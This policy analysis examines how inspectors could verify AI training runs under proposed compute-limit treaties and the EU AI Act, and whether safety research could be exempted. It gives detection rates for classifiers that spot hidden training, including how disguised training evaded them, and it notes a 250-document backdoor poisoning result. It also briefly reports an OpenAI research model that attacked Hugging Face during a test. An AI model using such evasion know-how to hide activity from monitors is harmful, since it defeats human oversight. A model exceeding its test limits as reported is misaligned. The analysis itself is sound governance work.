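Monitoring can show how much computation a group of chips has done and roughly what kind of work it was, but not what the work was for. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model for comparison in a safety experiment. A company that just wanted a model of that size could have trained it in the same way, and a power meter would have given much the same readings.

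Whether a run's purpose matters depends on the rule. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applies whatever the purpose, so inspectors only have to find out how large the run is. Purpose does matter if a team wants an exemption from the limit, or under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which restricts research that makes AI more capable, even in small runs. In both cases, inspectors have to look at the code, the data and the people as well as the chips.

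### How much computation the chips can do

Under the draft treaty, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Scher and colleagues calculated how long a cluster of exactly that size would take to reach the treaty's thresholds. They assumed 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 has a top speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

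16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

A group with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore pass the notification threshold in about a week, but would struggle to reach the prohibition threshold. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think training at such a small scale probably poses minimal risk. A safety study of 2 × 10²² FLOP would take the same chips about two weeks. The team would have to declare the study, but if they didn't, inspectors would have no equipment in place to detect it.

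Larger clusters are easier to find. According to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a cluster of 50,000 uses as much as a town. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 128 chips that O'Brien and colleagues used for a training run would be far too few for satellites to detect reliably.

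Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters will be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training needs less compute. Inspectors can still check declared facilities, because they can monitor each chip there however small the run, so most of the scrutiny falls on teams that declare their work, including honest safety researchers.

### Telling training from ordinary use

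In a declared facility, inspectors can try to find out whether the chips are training a model or only running a finished one (inference). Training takes about three times as much computation per token and repeatedly updates the model's parameters. It also requires much more communication between distant chips. In a common arrangement, groups of chips process different data and exchange their proposed parameter changes after every step, while groups that only run a model have little to exchange.

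Inspectors could use this difference to prevent training by slowing the connections between groups of chips, which could then still serve users but not efficiently train a model together. Scher warns that the right group size and connection speed are still undecided, and that the method may stop working if researchers get better at training over slow connections. Traffic inside a single server is less useful, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), because training and inference both split work between neighbouring chips. An approved safety run would need fast connections, so inspectors could only use this method on chips that are not supposed to be training.

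Another approach is workload classification, which uses software to identify the type of work from physical signals. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was 98.2 percent accurate, missing about 1 percent of the training and wrongly flagging about 3 percent of the other work. It was also more than 99 percent accurate on types of chip absent from its training data.

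The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and improving the classifier in response. The final classifier detected every disguise it had learned from. Its detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent against unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier version worked. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it.

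These results depend on honest readings, but the chips' owner controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume new hardware that prevents tampering and signs the readings. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives such hardware its lowest grade for readiness, meaning that it lacks even working prototypes. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals that do not depend on the chip's own reports, such as delays in calculations and memory access. These signals can indicate how heavily someone is using a chip, but inspectors need to know more than that.

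In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power each time the chip updated the parameters. Their classifier was 97 percent accurate on models that were not in its training data. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the four disguises they tried, and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the power drop raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

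Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to record the permitted work and had the monitor raise an alarm when the signal differed from those recordings, so the software did not have to learn what training looks like. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including five kinds of disguised training. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

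| Test | Evidence | Hardware | Result on ordinary training | Result on the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Nine types of chip, up to eight chips together | 98.2% overall accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cable | One H200 | 97% overall accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe, compared with recordings of permitted work | One H200 | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected |

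Kimpson's figures look best, but his model had only 168 million parameters, and nobody adapted the disguises to defeat his monitor. The method also needs good recordings of the permitted work. When he left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, an error inspectors would soon notice. If the recordings include training, whether by accident or on purpose, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can check for this fault by running known training, but the test does not reveal every case.

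False alarms are a practical problem even with an accurate classifier. If inspectors applied Rahman and Tajdari's classifier every 30 seconds to a chip that only ran finished models, an error rate of 3.06 percent would produce about 88 false alarms a day. Kimpson reduced false alarms by requiring three of five consecutive stretches to look suspicious. His monitor then raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 128 chips would still produce about 350 a day. A rate based on a single alarm is very rough, but inspectors would need a quick way to investigate alarms.

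None of these tests involved a large cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether a meter outside a facility could detect training from a regular pulse in the facility's total power use, around once a second in the paper's example. In the model, the facility's own electrical equipment could suppress the pulse.

A more basic limitation is that these methods are all designed to distinguish training from other activities, not one kind of training from another. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a safety team was training a model, which the team had already declared. Kimpson's method might work for comparing a training run with a recording of the declared one, but he tested it only with inference and idle time as the permitted work. It probably would not detect the team training the same model on different text.

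### Rerunning part of the job

Inspectors can learn more by repeating part of a declared run. They load one of its checkpoints, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If it does, the team probably did what it said during that part of the run. Scher points out that repeating a small part takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

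The chance of finding a false declaration depends on how much of the run inspectors repeat. Suppose they divide a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP into 100 equal parts, and 10 of these differ from the declaration. If they repeat five parts at random, they have a 42 percent chance of including at least one that differs. Repeating 20 parts raises the chance to 90 percent but takes 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the original computation.

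Inspectors also need to know that the chips were not doing something else at the same time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes network taps, devices that would record random samples of the data entering and leaving each AI chip. Inspectors could compare the samples with the declared code to check that the cluster ran that code and nothing else. They might also use the taps to confirm that most of the cluster's memory held the declared model, which would leave little room for a second one.

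It is unclear how close these methods are to practical use. In 2025 Scher described research on verifying chip use as early-stage. A month earlier, Barnett and colleagues had given data-centre monitoring their highest readiness grade, but that category also includes simple measures such as off switches for the chips. Tamper-resistant readings, power monitoring of whole facilities, and rerunning combined with network taps still appear to need a realistic test on a large cluster. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, three include rerunning and seven include on-site inspectors.

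### Inspecting a declared filtering study

A hypothetical team wants to know whether removing documents about dangerous biology makes a model safer. It plans to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of filtered text and compare it with an unfiltered model that already exists. The usual formula gives:

6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP

If a training run would use twice the compute at which the draft treaty requires notification, the team must submit its training code, data and FLOP estimate before it starts. The treaty's technical body can reject the run if the team does not give it enough access to the data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must also be at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or ask for changes.

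Inspectors can easily check the estimate from the number of chips and the running time. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 128 H100s would finish the run in about four and a half days. If the inspectors know only those two numbers and assume utilization between 30 and 50 percent, they can put the total between 1.5 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. That range is too wide to rule out some additional training. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same chips well over seven months at 40 percent utilization, so the team could not pass it off as this study.

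The data are harder to check, because a person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need more than 3,000 years to finish them. Inspectors would have to search the text automatically and read samples. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains 500 million documents. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about 8 percent of documents. If the team had not applied a similar filter, a random sample of 100,000 documents would contain about 8,000 that it should have removed, and inspectors would almost certainly notice them.

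Inspectors who check a sample of the training data could easily miss a small number of unusual documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a model. A sample of 100,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of including any of them, and an inspector might not recognise one as harmful. This matters even if the team is honest, because somebody else could have put the documents on the web.

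The inspectors could therefore use several checks, each of which would reveal a different kind of problem:

| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time and power | A run many times larger than declared | A modest amount of extra training |
| Workload classification | Training on chips that should be idle or running finished models | Whether the declared training is for safety |
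| Reading the code | A different model or an unapproved technique | What the team will do with the finished model |
| Sampling the data | A missing filter, or a large amount of undeclared text | A few hundred harmful documents |
| Rerunning parts of the job | Large departures from the declared code or data | Short departures in parts that nobody repeats |
| Testing checkpoints | Unexpected knowledge of dangerous biology | Abilities that nobody tests |
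| Interviews and whistleblowers | A different purpose known to the staff | A purpose that everyone conceals, or that changes later |

Together these checks provide good evidence of what the team trained, but weaker evidence of why. The experiment's design offers more clues. A real filtering study needs an unfiltered model for comparison, and the team should be able to explain which result would count against its method. A company that wanted only a capable model would have less reason to plan this comparison, though it could add one to make its application look convincing. An honest team might also decide later to use its model as a product.

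### How a list of approved techniques could block safety research

The inspectors must also check that the run uses only techniques approved by the treaty's technical body, a rule that applies to all training above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues want to stop very large runs and also secret progress in AI methods. They would treat a new method in a declared run as evidence that someone had done restricted research.

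This could be a serious obstacle for safety researchers, who often want to test new training methods. The draft includes data curation and data generation among the methods used to create advanced models. A new data filter might therefore need approval even if the rest of the training was ordinary. So might the synthetic stories that Tice and colleagues added to their training data. LawZero could face more difficulty, because it wants to train a different kind of model from the ones companies use now.

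The technical body can add methods to the approved list, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. It would also have to decide how much evidence to require. A team can test a new method below 10²² FLOP without using the list, although the restrictions on research still apply. If the technical body wants proof that the method works at a larger scale, the team may have to do the run it is asking permission for. Small experiments can be misleading. For example, Rathi and Radford found that their filter became more effective in larger models.

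Some safety methods also make models more capable, so it would be better to judge a method and its possible uses separately from the team's intentions than to approve everything labelled as safety research. For example, the technical body could allow a new filter in one experiment without adding it to the general list. The team could then test its idea, but others could not use the filter in declared runs.

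### What inspectors can learn from a partly trained model

Under the draft treaty, the technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run and for the final model. For the filtering study, inspectors could test the model with questions about dangerous biology like those O'Brien and colleagues used. If the new model scored much higher than their filtered models, the filter might have failed, or the team might not have used it.

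A low score would be less informative, especially early in training. Even an unfiltered model would know little biology at that stage, so it too might do no better than guessing. The test also wouldn't measure other abilities, such as hacking. And a model that has finished only pre-training may be bad at following instructions, so inspectors might underestimate what it could do after further training.

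Inspectors could learn more by fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint themselves to see how easily it gains dangerous knowledge. A test of this kind by O'Brien and colleagues took 17 hours on two chips. That is only about a four-hundredth of the declared run's chip time, but the whole run lasts just four and a half days. The team might have to pause while it waited for the results, or the inspectors might learn of a problem only after the model had trained much further. The inspectors would also need a secure place to run the tests, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed.

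If the tests show "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order the team to pause the run and can also pause others of the same type. This power is useful, but Scher and colleagues do not define what counts as worrisome. A pause makes sense if a biology-filtered model unexpectedly becomes good at hacking, but less so if a model shows a fault that researchers deliberately trained into it. For example, Tice and colleagues expected their stories about badly behaved AI systems to make a model choose more harmful actions. An inspector who did not know this could mistake the expected result for an accident.

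Teams could reduce the risk of such false alarms by stating before the run what results they expect and what results would make them stop. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the fault the team meant to produce was dangerous in a model with those abilities. Stopping the run is always possible, but doing so in every uncertain case would stop legitimate safety experiments as well as prohibited runs. Koopmanschap and Barten see complete shutdown as the last resort that makes rules enforceable at monitored facilities.

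### Learning about purpose from the people involved

Researchers usually know why they are training a model, so interviews can provide evidence that chips and code cannot. The draft treaty allows American and Chinese officials to interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in related fields. Their home governments may supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. An interviewer could ask members of the filtering team separately what they expect to find and what they will do with the model. Conflicting answers would give the inspectors a reason to look more closely.

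There may be few enough experts for governments to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and governments could partly track them too. But Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the weak points in the plan. A small group working on ordinary computers would be especially hard to find.

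The draft also allows auditors to work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, which could describe many safety laboratories. An auditor who attends meetings and sees how plans develop should understand a project better than an inspector who visits once to approve a run. The auditor might notice, for instance, that a filtering team had started to select models for general performance. Barnett and colleagues compare this role to compliance monitors in finance and think it would take significant effort to implement.

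Whistleblowers could reveal what auditors and inspectors miss. The draft protects people who report violations, including false declarations, and cancels any contract that would stop them from speaking. Governments would also offer them and their families asylum. A credible report could lead to an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours of approval. But the United States and China would both have to approve inspections at first, so either could block one. Barnett and colleagues consider whistleblowing ready to use because it needs no new technology, but people may not come forward.

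### What inspectors should be allowed to see

Checks that reveal more about a project's purpose also tend to expose more of its secrets. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used contain no text, model parameters or training code, so they reveal very little about why someone is training a model. Even physical signals may not be completely private. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier research in which attackers used such signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models.

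The draft treaty tries to protect training data by having the team supervise access and by keeping a log of it. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. But the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A safety team might therefore hesitate to submit a promising new method, particularly if it also made models more capable.

The team filtering out dangerous data must submit the text it trains on, but the most harmful documents are among those it removed. Inspectors may want to see these to check the filter, but a collection of them could help someone make a weapon. Letting a few specialists examine a sample at the team's premises would be safer than sending copies to several governments.

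Technology could keep some of this information private. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap at the edge of a data centre that would keep only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the traffic. Inspectors could later check data the operator showed them against the hashes, without having stored the data themselves. The design focuses on companies that run models for customers, and inspectors would probably need more taps inside the facility to follow the calculations in a training run.

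Some companies have also promised to let outsiders work more closely with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither arrangement seems to have produced public results yet, so it is too early to say how well they work.

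The value of embedded evaluators will depend on what they can see and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack is a warning, because it left out the training runs in which the worrying behaviour began. An embedded evaluator who could see only finished models would have a similar problem judging a safety experiment, because much of the evidence about its purpose comes from plans and decisions made before training starts.

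## What do current laws and proposed treaties say about research runs?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois attach legal duties to the development of very large AI models, but none of them forbids a training run because of its size. Under EU law, a team that trains a large model purely for safety research owes the regulator little or nothing while the model stays in the laboratory. Several proposed treaties would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute, but no government has adopted any of them. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows exemptions for safety work, but leaves it unclear whether they cover training a new model.

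### The European Union's threshold

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its total training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. About 30 models had passed that figure by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty.

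The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the strict duties apply. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can classify the model itself.

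The two weeks can start while the model is still training. A developer may therefore have to notify before training is complete, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines. The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year but has been able to since 2 August 2026, according to its notice on enforcement powers.

The Commission may also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The official text of July 2026 still gives 10²⁵ FLOP, although Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10²⁶.

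Published safety experiments are far below either figure. The longest runs by O'Brien and colleagues took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of the EU threshold. Even the hypothetical poisoning experiment on a 130-billion-parameter model would take a fifth of that threshold.

That experiment would, however, exceed the Commission's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which is one of three conditions for classifying a model as general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists the other two. The model must be able to produce language, images or video, and must perform a wide range of tasks competently. A weather model would normally fail the last condition, however much compute its training used. A language model with 130 billion parameters would probably meet all three, so a team that released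 it in Europe would have the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

### How the AI Act treats research

Article 2 of the Act contains two relevant exclusions. The first covers models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The second covers any research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or enters service. A university that will use its model only in experiments can rely on the first, and a company that hopes to sell its model eventually can rely on the second until release.

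The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. In a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, the lawmakers wrote that they wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research, and they extended the exclusion to research aimed at a product. None of these passages mentions a compute limit, so they apply to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as much as to one of 10²⁰.

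If the EU AI Act does not apply to a model before release, a developer should have nothing to report until then, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission during training. The most natural solution is that the duty applies only to developers that already intend to release their models. But this makes a developer's legal position depend on its plans, which can change and which outsiders can't easily check.

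Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to find out whether a safety method still works at that scale. Its position under the Act would depend on what it does with the model:

| What the company does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Keeps the model in the laboratory and uses it only for research | Outside the Act |
| Plans from the start to release the model in Europe | Must notify the Commission, probably before training ends |
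| Decides to release it after the research is over | The strict duties apply by the time of release, but it is unclear when the two weeks for notification begin |
| Lets its own staff use it for everyday work, such as programming | Arguably inside the Act, since research is no longer the sole purpose |
| Publishes the parameters so that others can repeat the experiment | Probably inside the Act, since anyone can now use the model for anything |

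The last row is awkward for safety researchers, because publishing a model is often the best way to let others check a result. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models. At their scale, this created few legal obligations in Europe, but releasing a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would probably bring a safety team under the rules for the most capable commercial models.

The exclusion for work before release also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. AISI deliberately gave models access to the open internet in its hacking exercise. A European laboratory that did the same with its own unreleased model might lose the exclusion's protection. Other EU law applies to research whether or not the exclusion does.

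OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and the model did its damage during a test. An exclusion that lasts until release makes sense if models do most of their harm after release, but it could leave a model like this one outside the Act's rules on systemic risk when the model is most dangerous.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also impose duties on large-scale developers without banning large runs. SB 53, as signed in September 2025, covers developers that train, or begin to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

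New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. Lawmakers amended it before it became law, so a university planning a run cannot rely on the earlier wording.

At California's threshold, an academic exemption would make little difference for now. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use more than 3,000 times as much compute as the longest runs by O'Brien and colleagues. The safety researchers most likely to pass this threshold work at the largest AI companies, so an exemption for universities would not help them.

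### Thresholds in the proposed treaties

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification and leave the limits unspecified. The other four, all from 2025, give figures for the limits: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

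| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing begins | Prohibition begins | Rule for post-training | Rule for the speed of a group of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence needed for changes that increase capability | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, prohibited above 10¹⁹ |
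| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | None given | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, prohibited above 10²⁰ |

The highest prohibition threshold is a thousand times the lowest. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a team could train a model with up to about 91 billion parameters under the lowest threshold, 290 billion under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and 2.9 trillion under the highest.

For safety research at its present scale, the choice of treaty matters more than the wording of any exemption. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid the poisoning experiment with 130 billion parameters. The experiment would be legal under the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and it would be too small to need a licence under the limits on total compute in the other two proposals.

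The limits on speed could still affect a small experiment. One H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10¹⁷ FLOP per second corresponds to about 100 of these chips. O'Brien and colleagues used 128:

128 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

If Miotti and colleagues' threshold applies to a cluster's top speed, that study would have needed a licensed cluster, even though its runs used less than 1/300 of the licensing threshold for total compute.

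Speed limits also restrict how quickly anyone could break the main limit. A cluster running at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years. At Aguirre's maximum, which is ten times higher, it would take about 116 days. Both would take longer in practice because real clusters run below their top speed. A safety team that overshot its plan at these speeds would have plenty of time to notice.

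### The limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect a dangerous model to need more than that with current algorithms and wanted a buffer against algorithmic progress. The limit is slightly below what models near the state of the art in August 2025 used, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters defend a fixed number by citing arms control treaties. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what countries already had and required several powers to scrap warships.

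The 1974 treaty is a precedent for handling accidental crossings. Because nobody can predict the yield of a nuclear test exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The training rules in MIRI's draft have no similar allowance. One is less necessary for training runs, because developers can predict compute much more accurately than weapons designers can predict yield, but the uncertainties over counting described earlier would justify a small margin.

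The separate limit on post-training is broader than its purpose requires. Scher and colleagues meant it for powerful models that existed before the treaty, but their definition of post-training also covers the later training of new models. A safety team might pre-train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to teach it to be honest. The total of 7 × 10²³ FLOP is below the main limit of 10²⁴, but the second stage alone is twice the post-training limit of 10²³. The wording therefore forbids an experiment that the drafters' explanation of the limit would allow.

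A team could also break the rules without changing its plan, because the limits can change. The head of the treaty's technical body, the Director-General, may change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, extends it. The team in the opening example planned a run of 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 500 A100s at least ten weeks. If the limit fell to 5 × 10²³ FLOP in the eighth week, the run would already be over it. The draft does not specify whether a team may finish a run that inspectors approved under the old limit.

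### Who can grant a carve-out

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body grant carve-outs for particular kinds of work. Its examples are medical technology, self-driving vehicles and "safety evaluations", and it also allows carve-outs for anything else that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can either permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the technical body's oversight or create a presumption that the technical body will approve a run in the monitored band.

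MIRI has published two versions of this clause. The earlier one is Article IV of the treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The later one is in the November 2025 paper. The two versions set the same thresholds and list almost the same activities, but they give the decision to different people.

| | Version published with the book | Paper of November 2025 |
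|---|---|---|
| Who grants a carve-out | The treaty's agency, after a two-thirds vote of its Executive Council | The technical body, with no vote required |
| Who can stop it | More than a third of the council | Any single member of the council |
| What happens if officials do not answer an ordinary application in the monitored band | The run counts as approved after 30 days, unless the agency extends the period | The run cannot start, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
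| Who learns about a declared run | The agency, which informs other countries only if it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |

The effect of the change depends on the size of the council. With two members, the earlier version's two-thirds rule requires both to vote in favour, whereas under the later version a carve-out takes effect if neither objects. The later version is then easier for a safety team, because it does not need to win votes from both governments. If the council grew to nine members, a single hostile government could block an experiment under the later version but not under the earlier one, which would require six votes in favour.

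The November draft sets no deadline for a veto, so a government could apparently stop a run months after it began, when the team had spent most of its budget. A safety team would want the technical body to settle this before the team bought any chip time.

For ordinary runs in the monitored band, the earlier version is more favourable to researchers. An application is approved automatically if the agency neither answers it nor extends the period, and the team's government can appeal against excessive delays. Scher and colleagues dropped these protections to give closer control to the two countries whose participation they consider essential.

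A carve-out under the November draft may not remove the need for that control. The presumption of approval comes from the technical body, and the clause does not suspend the separate requirement for written approval from both countries' inspectors. A team with a carve-out could therefore still have to persuade the inspectors.

### Does "safety evaluations" include training a new model?

Neither version defines "safety evaluations". AI researchers usually use the term for tests of an existing model, most of which need no training and therefore no exemption. But the clause is about training runs, so it must cover more than asking a model questions.

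Some training is part of a test. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible so that OpenAI could judge the risk of releasing it, and a technical body could reasonably call that a safety evaluation. Other runs train a new model to study safety, as in the poisoning and filtering experiments. Those researchers evaluated a danger or a safeguard, but they had to build the models first.

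MIRI's May 2026 summary slightly supports the broader reading. It describes the exemptions as covering specialised training runs, for instance for "narrow safety or medical purposes", which seems to include more than tests of finished models. However, "narrow" could exclude a large general-purpose language model, even one trained to answer a single safety question. The summary is also informal and would not bind anyone interpreting the treaty.

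The table applies the clause to three experiments discussed earlier.

| Experiment | Position without a carve-out | Is it a "safety evaluation"? |
|---|---|---|
| Training an existing open model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP to find out what an attacker could do | Prohibited, as post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Probably, since the training is part of a test |
| Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, using 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Unclear, since the team builds a new model to test a safeguard |
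| Training a model with 130 billion parameters to study poisoning, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Doubtful, since the team builds a new and much larger general-purpose model |

The first experiment has the strongest case for being an evaluation, but it reveals another gap in the clause, which mentions runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and runs in the monitored band but not the special limit on post-training. The technical body could probably include such a run anyway, because the clause lists two things a carve-out may do without ruling out others. A government that disliked the experiment could argue that a carve-out may do only those two things.

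The third experiment might still qualify as one of the other activities that the Director-General considers safe. The Director-General would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, and the drafters doubt that anyone can predict what a new model will be able to do. The judgement would have to be based on the experiment's design, smaller models and the laboratory's security. The draft lists no criteria for the decision.

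It is also uncertain how much of the treaty a carve-out would suspend. The clause deals with the size of a run. The treaty states no exception to the rule that all training above 10²² FLOP must use approved techniques, or to the inspectors' right to demand changes. Its research restrictions are in a different article and, according to MIRI's summary, cover training methods that would significantly increase a general-purpose model's capabilities towards superintelligence, or greatly reduce the compute needed to develop one. A team might get permission for a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and still be unable to use the new safety method it wanted to test.

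Article XIII of the treaty, as MIRI summarises it, separately allows the treaty's own technical body to test new models so that it can update the training thresholds. The body may share summaries of the results, but the details stay secret unless the Director-General decides that releasing them would reduce the chance of human extinction. Outside safety researchers might never see the data, so they could not count on these tests to replace their own experiments.

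The carve-out clause sets no upper limit on compute, so the technical body could in principle authorise a safety run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the prohibition threshold. The clause also has no rules for the finished model. The team might have to delete the model, hand it to the technical body or lock it away, or they might be free to keep using it for other research. If the model turned out to be dangerous, what happened to it would matter more than whether the run had been legal.

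## Should safety research be allowed to exceed the limit?

The carve-out clause lets the Director-General approve many safety runs above the limit, or none. People who fear advanced AI disagree about how many to approve. Some would permit most safety research, others would grant exceptions case by case, and others would allow no exemptions.

### Permitting most safety research

The case for broad permission rests on the idea that researchers learn to make AI safe mainly by experimenting on capable models. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued this in a 2023 debate among people who were all worried about AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, she thought safety research done before capable models existed was worse than useless, because it led researchers into dead ends that still confuse them. Her examples included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.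 Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction later research took.

Belrose opposed any pause and was not asking for an exemption, but if she is right, a pause that exempts safety research would do less harm than one that doesn't. She also predicted that researchers would need government approval because their work might make AI more capable, and that this would slow them down as drug regulation slows medical research.

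Someone can support a halt and still want broad permission for safety research. A halt gives researchers time, but they also need computing power, money, skilled colleagues and capable AI systems, which they can study and use as assistants. A treaty that provides time but restricts these other resources might produce less safety research overall. Researchers should therefore work with the most capable models they can handle at low risk, and use tests to identify them.

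Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, develops part of this argument in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He wants AI systems to do much of the work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) because human researchers are scarce and slow. He calls alignment research on real AI systems "the key goal of capability restraint". A treaty would then have to allow researchers to use capable models and enough chips to run them. Researchers would mostly need access to models, and would need an exemption from the limit only if the existing models were not good enough.

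### Granting exceptions one at a time

Under a case-by-case system, a team that cannot answer a safety question within the limit would ask the treaty's governing body for more compute. Independent experts would check that the question matters and that the team could not answer it with a smaller experiment. If the experts agreed, the governing body could provide the chips, perhaps in its own data centre. Supporters see no need for a general exemption because they expect that governments that fear AI enough to sign a treaty would take such requests seriously.

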